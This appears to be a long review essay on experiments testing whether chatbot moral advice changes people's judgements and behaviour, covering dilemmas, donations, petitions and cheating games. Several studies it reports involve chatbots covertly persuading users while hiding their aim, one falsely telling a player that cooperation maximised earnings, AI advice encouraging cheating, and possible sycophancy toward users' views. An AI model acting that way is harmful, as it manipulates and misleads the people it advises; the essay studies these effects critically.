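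Companies also publish rules for their models. In versions from 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec told its models to discuss morally ambiguous questions thoughtfully rather than avoid them, to explain how ethical theories might conflict, and to say clearly that fundamental violations of human rights are wrong. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asked the model to give balanced information on contested questions, such as the ethics of abortion, and generally not to volunteer its own opinion. Both companies try to separate contested questions from settled ones, and each decides which are which. Nadia's question doesn't fit well in either group, because it isn't a famous controversy and people don't all agree about it.

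*Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025) proposes that the public should be able to contest the norms an AI advisor applies. It also warns that personalised advice can turn an injustice into a project of self-improvement. An advisor might help Nadia become more patient with her father without ever asking why her brother does none of the caring. A habit of overlooking the brother would be much harder to contest than a published rule, because it might have come from thousands of small preferences in training and appear in no document.

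## When AI advice changes moral judgements, is it the reasons that do it?

Weighing an advisor's reasons gives people some protection against its biases, and much more than simply adopting its verdicts does, because they can reject reasons that seem weak. Chatbots usually give a verdict and reasons together, so when someone changes their mind after reading an answer, either could have caused the change. Some researchers have tried to separate the two effects by removing the reasons or making them absurd. Others have checked whether the new view lasts.

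### Taking the reasons away

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) used the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a stranger off a bridge would stop a runaway trolley and save five people. In May 2023, 1,269 people read advice for or against pushing him and then gave their own view. Some read a recommendation with an argument, and others read only the recommendation. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT, which had written it, or to a "moral advisor". The table shows the percentage who thought it right to push the stranger.

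| Advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70 | 27 |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77 | 23 |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75 | 18 |
| Moral advisor, no argument | 78 | 19 |

The recommendation had a large effect on people's moral judgements, and adding an argument to it had no detectable further effect. People did notice the arguments, since they rated advice that included one about two-thirds of a point more plausible on a scale from 0 to 6. But they were no more likely to follow it.

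Because everyone received advice, the experiment doesn't show what these people would have thought without it. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 130 people in Japan about the same dilemma, and 27% approved of pushing the man before they saw any advice. If the people in the first experiment were similar, most of the effect came from the advice to push him. The first experiment's percentages also cover only those who could say afterwards what the advice was and who gave it, so less attentive readers may have been less affected.

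Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any way out of a painful dilemma and justify taking it afterwards. Among participants who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT found it more plausible than those who thought the same advice came from a moral advisor, even though they saw ChatGPT as less of a moral authority. On this interpretation, they overrated the argument to make up for its source. But they may instead have expected less of a chatbot in 2023 and been pleasantly surprised.

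In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used dilemmas that someone might really ask a chatbot about, rather than ones few people ever face, such as whether to push someone off a bridge. In one, you have agreed to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200 and then discover that you could get $300 online. In their third study, 663 people in the UK gave their view of a dilemma, tried out an AI advisor on other problems, and then read its advice about the original dilemma before answering again.

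The advice always favoured the selfish option. One group read sensible reasons for it, for example that the extra $100 could pay for education and that the uncle would probably understand. A second group read the recommendation followed by a neutral restatement of the facts, which kept the length similar. A third group read absurd reasons, including that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated at the lower price.

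On a 100-point scale, the recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and the absurd reasons moved them about 7 points away from it. Sensible reasons were not significantly more persuasive than no reasons. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to the recommendation if the advice "seems good enough". The reaction to the absurd reasons suggests that people read the reasons, but mainly to check for signs of a problem.

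This is good evidence that the reasons added little, but it doesn't rule out a small effect. The average shift across the group given sensible reasons and the group given none was 8.4 points, which implies a shift of about 10 points for the group given sensible reasons. The researchers chose a sample size to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation in people's final answers, so they could easily have missed an extra 3 points.

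A bare recommendation may also remind people of reasons they already have. People know without being told that $300 is more than $200, and anyone who reads "push him" knows that there are five people on the track. So these experiments mostly tested whether it helps to spell out obvious reasons. A useful moral advisor would point out something the user had missed, as when a chatbot makes Nadia notice that her father can do nothing with the truth about his wife's death. To test whether such advice changes judgements, researchers would need to find a relevant consideration that most people overlook and reveal it to only some participants.

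The third study also tested only selfish advice. Someone who wants the extra $100 may need permission more than an argument, and a recommendation without reasons is enough to give permission. Persuading someone to give up money could take better reasons than persuading them to keep it.

Asking people what persuaded them wouldn't settle whether the reasons changed their judgements. Participants who read sensible reasons reported more rethinking than those who read none, but their answers did not change significantly more. Participants also tended to deny that the AI's recommendation was itself a reason to change their answer. A company that surveyed its users could therefore find that most believed they had weighed the arguments, even if most had deferred to the AI.

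### Deferring without much trust

If people defer to advice, we would expect them to defer more to an advisor they trust. In the first of their three studies, Landes and colleagues gave 189 people the same AI-written advice on six everyday dilemmas, but told some that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from Frederick Shields, a fictional philosopher with a PhD. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read unselfish advice. Participants considered Shields more reliable than ChatGPT, but advice attributed to him was no more persuasive.

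In the second study, 490 people used either a good AI advisor or one that the researchers had secretly instructed to be useless. When one user asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share of a group project, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Users rated its advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, while users of the good version rated theirs at 38. Both versions then gave the same sensible-looking advice about the laptop or a used car, and users found it equally persuasive from either one. On average, people's answers changed by 22 points after selfish advice and by 15 after unselfish advice.

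This seems to show that people ignore an advisor's record, but they may instead have changed their opinion of the AI when they read its final answer. By the end of the study, users of the useless version rated it at about 1, a large recovery after a single decent reply. They still trusted it less than the other group trusted theirs, yet they followed its advice just as much.

Sliwa defends relying on other people's moral judgement with the example of a couple who consult a friend because they have good reason to trust her. The participants in these studies deferred less selectively. Even people who think deference can be responsible should therefore worry about this kind, because it gives good advisors little advantage over bad ones.

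Whether AI advice changes a moral judgement may depend more on how uncertain the person is than on how much they trust AI. Tamura and colleagues asked 56 younger and 74 older adults about the footbridge dilemma and a version in which pulling a switch diverts the trolley towards one person. ChatGPT then argued against each person's answers from five perspectives, and 37% reversed their judgement about the footbridge and 32% about the switch. Neither general trust in AI nor experience of using chatbots predicted who changed their mind, but people who had found a decision difficult were more likely to reverse it.

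Among older adults, those who changed their minds about the footbridge scored lower on nearly all the cognitive tests. That would be surprising if people mostly changed their minds because they followed a complicated argument particularly well. Tamura and colleagues suggest that some of them relied on the AI for part of their thinking.

Still, people can reasonably reconsider a decision they were unsure about, and some may have found a good objection in the AI's reply. The experimenter also reminded participants of their first answer and had them read the objections aloud. The study had no group that was simply asked to think again, so it isn't clear how many reversals the AI caused.

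### Separating two moral inclinations

People with different moral views can give the same answer to a dilemma. Someone who refuses to push the stranger may care a great deal about the rule against killing, or may not care much about the five people on the track. Process dissociation is a method of estimating the strength of these two concerns separately. The psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied it to moral dilemmas in 2013.

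The method compares two kinds of dilemma. In an incongruent dilemma, breaking a moral rule would have the better result, as when a surgeon could kill one patient to save five. In a congruent dilemma, breaking the rule would do more harm than good, as when the surgeon could kill one patient to spare five others a headache. A person who cares only about results will accept the killing in the first case and reject it in the second, while someone who cares only about the rule will reject both.

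Let *U* be the probability that concern for results decides a person's answer. When it doesn't, let *D* be the probability that the rule against causing harm decides it. If neither does, the model assumes that the person accepts the harmful act. This gives two equations:

P(reject, congruent) = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*

P(reject, incongruent) = (1 − *U*) × *D*

Subtracting the second from the first gives *U*, and dividing the second by 1 − *U* gives *D*. Suppose someone answers ten dilemmas of each kind before talking to a chatbot. The table shows two ways her answers might change.

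| | Rejects, congruent | Rejects, incongruent | *U* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| Cares more about results | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Accepts harm more readily | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

A test with only trolley-style dilemmas could not distinguish the two changes, because in both cases she now rejects the harmful act in three of the ten dilemmas. The congruent dilemmas show that in one case she has become more sensitive to results, and in the other more willing to hurt people for little benefit. Nobody would want a moral advisor to have the second effect. However, process dissociation uses only people's verdicts, so it cannot show whether they understand the reasons for them. It also fails for anyone whose *U* is exactly 1, because calculating *D* would mean dividing by zero.

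Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, used this method to test two chatbots built on GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and one that was utilitarian. The 124 participants first judged 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots, chosen at random, before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the same dilemmas without a chatbot. The table gives their average scores, which the researchers standardised.

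| Chatbot and inclination | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based: rules | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based: results | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian: rules | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian: results | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued for and did not significantly change the other. The utilitarian chatbot, for example, made people more sensitive to results but not noticeably less concerned about rules. The hopeful explanation is that the conversation drew their attention to a consideration they had been neglecting. But we would expect the same pattern if they had adopted the chatbot's verdicts, because a utilitarian accepts harm when it produces a better result and rejects it when it doesn't.

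### Does a lasting change show understanding?

After two weeks, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot kept about 72% of their original shift, and those who had talked to the utilitarian one kept about 81%. Lyu and colleagues infer that participants had internalised the arguments rather than complying superficially. Because only the rule-based group's decline was statistically significant, they also suggest that utilitarian views last longer. That goes too far, since the two declines were similar in size (0.23 and 0.16).

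The lasting difference between the groups is fairly convincing. Both groups answered the same questions the same number of times, so practice alone cannot explain it. The difference also remained after the chatbots were gone, so participants passed the removal test, at least in their judgements. They weren't just agreeing with the chatbots to be polite.

But people can internalise a view without understanding it, as they can with a slogan. Participants may also have remembered their earlier answers and wanted to be consistent. Two weeks is long enough to forget some of the 20 dilemmas, but people would probably remember a few of the more gruesome ones.

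Chatbots can push people in opposite directions, but this doesn't prove that those people were deferring, since there are serious arguments both for respecting moral rules and for preventing as much suffering as possible. A juror who hears only the prosecution may convict for good reasons, and would perhaps have acquitted after hearing only the defence. But nobody can understand why an act is right if it is wrong. Where the two groups reached opposite verdicts on a dilemma, at most one of them could have gained that understanding, yet both changes lasted. A lasting change of view is therefore poor evidence that the person understands why the new view is true.

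Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tried to shift the same people's moral judgements in both directions. In Hong Kong, 53 young adults rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The acts included a manager promoting a relative who was bad at her job. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. Four of the conversations were about the act, and four were about harmless topics such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

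The chatbot tried to make people more lenient about an act if they had rated it above 5, and stricter if they had rated it below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. In the stricter condition, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. These figures come from only 26 people, because many participants had not rated any of the relevant acts low enough to be in this condition. In the more lenient condition, the average for 47 people fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8.

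The chatbot therefore nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway (regression to the mean). Teng and colleagues checked for this drift using the acts that people had not discussed, and found no significant drift immediately after the conversation. But by the two-week follow-up, ratings had also fallen for undiscussed acts that people had initially rated highly. Some of the apparently lasting leniency could therefore be drift. The researchers could have avoided this problem by choosing the chatbot's direction at random for every act.

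Talking about pets is also a weak comparison, because someone who spends five minutes thinking about why a manager might promote a relative may moderate an extreme view even if the chatbot isn't trying to change it. Comparing the persuasive conversation with a neutral discussion of the same act would have shown how much of the change came from the persuasion.

The reported effect sizes also appear to be wrong. Teng and colleagues give values of Cohen's *d* as high as 1.6 just after the conversation and above 2 at the follow-up, and say the effect grew stronger. In a comparison like this, Cohen's *d* is usually the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. The reported values match the study's own *p*-values only if they are those standard deviations rather than *d*. For the stricter condition, the average rise of 1.25 divided by 1.58 gives a *d* of about 0.79, which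 falls to 0.65 at the follow-up. Across both conditions, the corrected values are between about 0.5 and 0.8. These effects are still substantial, but they show no clear sign of growing.

Teng and colleagues also say that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them. Their evidence is that participants found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing, but people can like someone who is obviously trying to change their minds.

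The persuasive chatbot did at least discuss reasons. Its instructions were to ask people why they had chosen their rating and to raise further considerations through questions, while hiding which way it was pushing. It could mention foreseeable harm to argue for a stricter judgement, or the pressure someone was under to argue for a more lenient one. It was in effect a Socratic advisor with an agenda, and people may have been responding sensibly to a one-sided selection of reasons.

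### Carrying the view over to something else

People who understand why an act is wrong should be able to apply that reason to other judgements. The study in Hong Kong partly tested this, because participants also rated how severely each wrongdoer deserved to be punished. If they had come to think the manager was less blameworthy because of family pressure, they would normally want a lighter punishment too. But their punishment ratings did not fall significantly in the more lenient condition, and in the stricter condition they did not rise significantly until the follow-up. Teng and colleagues point out that they instructed the chatbot to target immorality ratings, not punishment. That may explain the result, but it suggests that the change was rather narrow.

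The second study by Lyu and colleagues tested whether the chatbots also affected political views. In it, 274 Americans worked through the same 20 dilemmas, alone or with one of the chatbots, and then gave their views on 11 proposed policies. The utilitarian chatbot again made people more utilitarian, but the researchers found no sign that this affected their views on any of the policies. The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's inclination to follow rules, which predicted less support for nearly all the policies. The largest estimated effect, on a policy of free choice about abortion, was about half a point on a seven-point scale.

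This is some evidence that a conversation about dilemmas such as the trolley problem can affect what people think about different subjects. But the policies were varied, including compulsory vaccination, the torture of terrorists and a ban on most private gun ownership. Someone who had understood why it is wrong to use a person merely as a means would have a strong reason to oppose torture, but much less reason to oppose the gun ban. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people became more anxious to avoid doing anything wrong and therefore preferred to leave the law as it was. If so, they applied a general caution to the policies rather than an understanding of particular reasons.

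The estimates also depend on a correlation, because the researchers could randomly assign people to chatbots but not to the resulting inclinations. People who care more about rules may differ in other ways, such as religion, that affect their views on abortion. The estimated effects are therefore less certain than the finding that the chatbots changed people's answers to the dilemmas.

Researchers can also study the reasoning directly. Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, had 217 university students discuss how to program a self-driving car that must endanger either its passenger or pedestrians. They talked online for ten minutes in groups of three. In some groups, one member was secretly an AI based on GPT-5. The AI was either supportive, encouraging agreement, or contrarian, questioning assumptions. Only about a quarter of the students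 who had an AI in their group detected it.

Human coders then counted how often the students supported a claim with a reason or acknowledged its limits. Students did so for 86% of their claims with the supportive AI and 76% without an AI. The contrarian AI made no clear difference (77%), which is a little discouraging for designers who expect an advisor to improve people's reasoning by challenging them. Students also changed topics less often in discussions with either AI.

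Afterwards, each student chose an option again and wrote a justification alone. About a fifth changed their choice, but having an AI in the group had no reliable effect on whether they did, or on how complex their justifications were. Jin and colleagues measured complexity by the variety of moral concerns and how they were connected. The supportive AI seems to have improved the conversation but not what students could do alone a few minutes later.

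Ten minutes may be too short for that. The measures are also imperfect, because a claim counts as supported even if the reason is terrible, and a simple justification can be better than a complex one. Students may also have given more reasons just because the other member of the group did, much as people speak more formally to someone who is formal with them. A longer study could check whether this becomes a habit.

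### An experiment that could tell

To test whether an advisor had helped people understand why they should sell the laptop to their uncle as promised, researchers could randomly assign participants to receive a bare recommendation, a good argument for it, a bad but plausible argument for it, or no advice. The bad argument might be that people who break promises always regret it. Unlike the claim about sentient laptops, this might convince someone who checked only whether the advice sounded sensible. If it persuaded people as much as the good argument did, they probably weren't weighing the reasons very carefully.

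Two weeks later, without the advisor, the same people could judge new cases. In one, the uncle has already turned down another laptop because he was relying on the deal. In another, he has found a cheaper laptop and would be glad to get out of the deal. People who understand that the promise matters partly because the uncle is counting on it should see a stronger obligation in the first case and hardly any in the second, while those who have learned only that they should sell him the laptop will give the same answer to both.

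The researchers could also challenge people's new views. Some participants would hear a bad objection, such as that family promises don't count because nobody writes them down, and others would hear a good one, such as that the uncle secretly plans to resell the laptop. People who understand the reasons should mostly dismiss the first objection and take the second seriously. The test needs both because a stubborn person could dismiss the bad objection without understanding the reasons.

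Finally, as with Nadia, the researchers could discredit the advisor and see whether people could still explain their new view. Experiments that assign people to opposing chatbots are well suited to this, because the researchers would only have to tell participants truthfully that their chatbot was told to argue for one side and that other participants' chatbot argued for the other.

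## Does AI advice change what people do, and through which motives?

Someone can understand why she should sell her laptop to her uncle and still sell it to a stranger for $100 more. So to find out whether advice affects conduct, researchers have to give people a real choice, usually about money. The results so far depend heavily on what the researchers told the chatbot to do. Chatbots told to persuade people to make a particular choice have had large effects on behaviour, but the best test of a chatbot asked only to advise, by helping people make up their own minds, found no clear effect.

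### Advice about a donation

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 572 people, about 150 of whom served as advisors. The others entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with one of the advisors, and the rest decided without discussing it. The researchers explained the decision to the AI and asked it to stay on topic, but did not tell it to favour the charity.

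People who talked to the AI gave £25.80 on average, those who talked to another person gave £28.30, and those who talked to nobody gave £30.40. None of the differences was statistically significant. By a rough calculation from these figures, talking to the AI could have done anything from lowering donations by about £10 to raising them by about £1. So the AI may have had an effect, but the result is evidence that an ordinary conversation with a chatbot doesn't make people much more generous.

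The design may have limited the effect of advice. Before the conversation, people in the two advice groups said how much they planned to give, and they may have been inclined to stick to that amount. Their initial figure strongly predicted how much they finally gave.

The participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, and said it had changed their minds slightly more, but they gave no more to charity.

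The AI also suggested smaller donations, on average, in conversation than when it was asked to make the decision itself. When Maier and colleagues put the decision to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it suggested an amount to 64% of people, and these suggestions averaged £36.70. The human advisors who named an amount suggested almost the same, £35.90 on average.

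Maier and colleagues think the model moved towards the user's own view, which may be a form of sycophancy. But it might also have been responding to things a good advisor should consider. If someone mentions that her rent is overdue, "give it all away" is probably bad advice. Either way, many tests of moral reasoning ask a model only a single question, so they may be a poor guide to the advice people get from it.

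### Persuading people to act

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) told several leading chatbots to persuade people to sign a real petition, and not to reveal this aim. The petitions concerned subjects such as nuclear weapons, child poverty and the treatment of mother pigs. The two experiments involved 14,779 British adults, and the conversations lasted about seven minutes on average. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

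Compared with people who chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, those who talked to a persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second. In the first experiment, they also gave the organisation about 8p more from a bonus of 50p to £4.

The chatbots also changed people's opinions, but the conversations with the largest effects on opinion were not generally the ones with the largest effects on signing. The first experiment combined five models with three kinds of conversation. For each of the 15 combinations, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the average effects on support for the petition and on signing it. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, it was 0.18. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

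These correlations compare conditions rather than individuals, so they don't show whether the people who changed their minds were more likely to sign. Within each condition, the people who became more supportive could still have been the most likely to sign. Similarly, if eight schools have pupils of similar average height and weight, the schools with slightly taller pupils may not have heavier ones, even though taller pupils within each school tend to weigh more.

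The correlations are also very imprecise. With eight conditions, an observed correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.6 and 0.8, and with 15 conditions the range is still roughly −0.5 to 0.5. There could therefore be a correlation even though none was detected.

The results for particular strategies are better evidence of a gap between opinion and action. Giving people facts about the issue was among the most effective ways to change their opinions but the least effective way to get them to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

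The chatbots also seem to have changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while they affected signing mainly among people who already supported it. Suppose Helen sees nothing wrong with keeping pigs in small crates, while Tom has always thought it cruel. A chatbot might convince Helen that the matter is less simple than she thought, but she still doesn't sign. Tom's opinion has little room to change, but the chatbot might get him to sign. This analysis was exploratory, but it offers a plausible explanation for the gap between the effects on opinion and on signing. Tom already agreed with the petition, so he didn't need better moral judgement to act on it.

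### A chatbot against professional fundraisers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with professional canvassers in a separate set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The last experiment used 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. The canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade people by text chat to give some of a £1 bonus to that charity. The researchers told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve, and did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person.

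Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7p and talking to Claude raised it by about 21p. Talking to Claude led more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

The contest favored the AI because it could write longer messages faster. In the earlier experiments, on political opinions, AI models wrote about 294 words per message, while champion debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. They did not test this with donations, so the canvassers might have done better against an AI with those limits.

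The follow-up matters more for moral enhancement. About four and a half months after the conversations, the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus and again invited them to donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. This was a removal test, which checks whether a change in conduct lasts once the persuasion has stopped. If the first conversation had made people care much more about the charity's work, some of the extra generosity should have remained. But a ten-minute conversation may be too short to produce a lasting change, and the study could have missed a small one.

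The 21p can be compared only roughly with the result in Maier and colleagues' experiment. Both experiments invited people to share a windfall with a well-known charity, but they used different models, charities and sums of money, so they don't establish that AI makes people generous only when someone instructs it to. Today's chatbots evidently can increase this kind of giving, though whether they do probably depends a lot on what their developers want.

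### Eight strategies and the motives behind them

The second petition experiment compared eight strategies, and each could have led Tom to sign for a different reason. The table gives the most likely reasons. These are interpretations, because the researchers measured only whether people signed and what they said about the conversation.

| Strategy | What the chatbot tried to do | Why Tom might sign |
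|---|---|---|
| Emotional activation | Evoke empathy and outrage with vivid descriptions | He feels for the pigs, or wants to stop feeling upset |
| Information on the issue | Give facts and expert findings | He sees that something he cares about is at stake |
| Information on impact | Show what one person's action achieves | He no longer thinks signing is pointless |
| If-then plans | Settle when, where and how he will sign | He already wanted to, and now doesn't put it off |
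| Identity labels | Describe him as someone who acts on his values | He wants to live up to the description |
| Escalating commitment | Get him to agree to small things, then to a pledge | He doesn't want to be inconsistent or back out |
| Anticipated regret | Have him imagine how he will feel if he does nothing | He wants to avoid feeling guilty |
| All combined | Choose freely among the others | Any of these |

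The combined strategy raised signing the most, by 23.7 points, followed by if-then plans (21.2) and escalating commitment (20.6). The least effective of the eight strategies raised it by 16.2 points. Since such different appeals worked about equally well, much of their effect may have come from something they shared, such as several minutes of attention to the cause and a direct request to sign.

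Identity labels appeal to self-image. If Tom signs so that he can keep seeing himself as a man of principle, he resembles Arpaly's Madame Bovary, who enjoyed the romance of being good. He could become the person the label describes, but he has little reason to believe a chatbot that gives the same label to everyone it tries to influence.

Escalating commitment is harder to judge because it looks like Socratic questioning. A chatbot might get Tom to agree that pigs can suffer, then that it is wrong to make them suffer for cheap bacon, and then that people who think so should speak up. A Socratic advisor could ask him the same questions. But if Tom has second thoughts, a Socratic advisor should be as ready to help him take back an earlier answer as to help him draw the conclusion, while a persuader tries to make him feel that it is too late to back out. If he signs out of embarrassment, his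 motive is closer to conformity than to concern for pigs.

Appealing to anticipated regret may work by reminding Tom of a concern he already has, since he would regret doing nothing only if he cared about the pigs, or at least thought he should. So although he would be trying to spare himself a bad feeling, his motive may not be purely self-centred. The strategy becomes objectionable when the chatbot exaggerates, for instance by suggesting that he will feel guilty for years if he doesn't sign a petition.

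Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, provide a little evidence that people may give for the wrong sort of reason. They had 360 people each talk about a charity with one of eight chatbots with different personalities. Personality had no overall effect on donations. But people who talked to a pessimistic chatbot tended to give more, even though they felt worse, felt less affinity with the cause and trusted the chatbot less. Perhaps they gave more to relieve their gloom, though the tendency could also be due to chance.

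If-then plans are the least manipulative of the eight strategies. Psychologists call them implementation intentions and use them to help people do what they already intend to do. For example, someone who wants to give more to charity might decide, "If it is payday, then I will send £20 before I buy anything else." She has chosen in advance when to give, so she doesn't have to remember her intention or argue with herself when she is tempted.

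Such a plan leaves her motives unchanged, so it would not meet Douglas's original definition of moral enhancement. It is harder to say whether the plan meets Persson and Savulescu's standard, because putting something off is partly a failure to try, but the plan may work more like the rescuer's spectacles. The same kind of plan would help Viktor stop phoning his daughter just as well.

The petition experiment was not an ideal test of these plans, because people could sign straight after the conversation, with little time to forget or be tempted. The chatbot may simply have talked people through the next step, which is useful but different from helping them keep a resolution for a month.

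Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to rate how strongly they had experienced what each strategy was meant to produce, such as emotion or a sense of commitment. People mostly gave the highest ratings to the experience that their own chatbot's strategy was meant to produce. This suggests that the chatbots followed their instructions, but not that the experience made people sign.

The experiment with canvassers gives another reason to be careful with such ratings. The researchers told Claude to use information about impact, but participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven mechanisms they were asked about, with the largest gap for if-then plans. Claude may also have used other techniques. Or, as the researchers suggest, people who felt convinced may have rated it higher on everything.

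### Cooperation without kindness

Economists often study moral behaviour with games in which people can gain or lose small sums. Babin and Chauhan (2026), in *Chatbot or Humanaut?*, compared human and AI advice in three of these games. Both kinds made people more cooperative or generous, but human advice had a larger effect. They report that advice increased cooperation in a "stag hunt" by 14%, contributions to a shared fund by 19%, and gifts in a "dictator game" by 8%.

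The games differ in how much they reveal about motives. The appendix to an earlier version of *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (2024) gives their rules. In the stag hunt, two players separately choose Blue or Yellow. Yellow always pays 50 tokens, worth one cent each. Blue pays 100 if the other player also chooses it and nothing otherwise, so it pays more on average when the chance that the other player chooses Blue is above one half. A completely selfish player will therefore cooperate by choosing Blue if advice convinces her that the other player probably will too.

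The shared fund is a better test of generosity. The tokens that two players put in grow by half, and the players split the total equally. Each token a player contributes returns three-quarters of a token to each of them, so she loses a quarter of a token and the other player gains three-quarters. But she may contribute only because she expects the same in return. In the dictator game, one player divides 100 tokens and the other has to accept the result. Expectations about the other player matter much less there, so a change in giving is better evidence of a change in motive, though someone might still give to follow a norm or please the researchers.

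The stakes were tiny. In one version of the experiment, players chose whether to get advice from a fellow player or an AI, and those who chose a fellow player may have been more cooperative to begin with. Participants preferred human advice, whereas those in Maier and colleagues' experiment rated AI advice more highly. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because chatbots improved a great deal between the experiments and a live conversation is different from a short piece of text.

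Aharon, Ploner and Soraperra (2024), in *AI Advice and Cooperation*, show more directly how advice can make people cooperate without improving their motives. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators received 5 points each and two defectors received 2 each. If only one player defected, the defector received 7 points and the other player 1. Before choosing, participants could spend four minutes talking to a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to promote either cooperation or defection.

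The chatbot influenced people's choices even when they knew which option it was promoting. It also changed what they expected the other player to do. Someone who already wanted to cooperate with cooperative people might therefore have cooperated because the chatbot made her more optimistic about the other player, without changing what she cared about.

In one conversation, a participant asked for the best strategy to win, and the chatbot, which was promoting cooperation, replied that cooperating would maximise the player's earnings. This was false, because defecting pays 7 instead of 5 if the other player cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if the other player defects. Anyone who cooperated because of this answer was trying to make more money and had received bad financial advice, but a researcher who counted only cooperative choices would have recorded that choice as a success.

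### Advice to cheat

Among people who didn't know the chatbot's instructions, Aharon and colleagues found a clear effect on choices only when the chatbot promoted defection. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) found a similar imbalance in a larger experiment on honesty. In it, 1,817 people rolled a die in private and reported the result. Each point reported was worth 50p, and a randomly chosen tenth of the participants were paid. Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied, but honest reports should average about 3.5.

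Some people first read a short piece of advice that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty. Other participants had written some of the advice, and GPT-J, a small language model from 2021, had generated the rest. Those who received no advice reported an average of 3.98, so some people cheated even without advice. The table gives the averages for people who didn't know whether a person or an AI had written their advice.

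| Advice | Written by AI | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging honesty | 4.00 | 3.92 |
| Encouraging dishonesty | 4.59 | 4.58 |

Advice to cheat increased cheating, and advice to be honest had no detectable effect. Knowing that an AI had written the advice made no difference. The experiment can't rule out a useful effect of honest advice, because the results are compatible with a fall of up to about 0.28, more than half of the excess over 3.5. The advice also came from GPT-J, and current models, which are far more capable, might make a better case for honesty.

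Still, the imbalance is easy to understand. Everyone knows that lying about a die roll is dishonest, so a reminder adds little, whereas advice to lie gives an excuse to someone who wants the £3 but feels uneasy about lying. Similarly, in Landes and colleagues' laptop experiment, selfish advice changed people's answers more than unselfish advice did, so it may generally be easier for an advisor to remove a scruple than to create one.

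Participants' answers fit this explanation. Those who had read dishonest advice and knew its source rated lying as more justifiable than those who had read honest advice (41 versus 28 on a 100-point scale), and as more acceptable and more common. But they gave these ratings after reporting their die rolls, so some may have lied first and justified it afterwards. They generally held themselves more responsible than the advisor, with an average rating of about 28 on a scale where 0 meant they were fully responsible and 50 meant they shared responsibility equally.

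Advice can also lead others to excuse selfish behavior. In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior*, evaluators punished selfish people less if an advisor had recommended selfishness, and more if an advisor had recommended generosity. They held people more responsible for following selfish advice from an AI than from a person, but punished them equally in both cases.

Good advice can therefore influence behaviour independently of the reasons it gives. Suppose the nurse who gave a double dose knows that the hospital can read her conversations with the chatbot. Once it has advised her to report the mistake, keeping quiet will look worse than if she had never asked, and she may report it for that reason alone.

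### Conduct that is private, costly or lasting

None of these experiments measured moral motives well. Maier and colleagues asked a useful question, how much people had wanted to seem like a good person to their advisor, but did not report the answers. Most of the other evidence about motives comes from people describing a conversation they had just had.

Some of the experiments, however, varied the circumstances in ways that help separate motives. In the die rolls, no one could identify a liar, so participants had no audience, and advice to be honest had no detectable effect. When people made a later donation decision without the persuader present, the extra giving was no longer detectable. These were different experiments with different people, so they don't show that the same good deed would disappear under both conditions. But they give little support to the idea that a short conversation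 leaves people with better motives.

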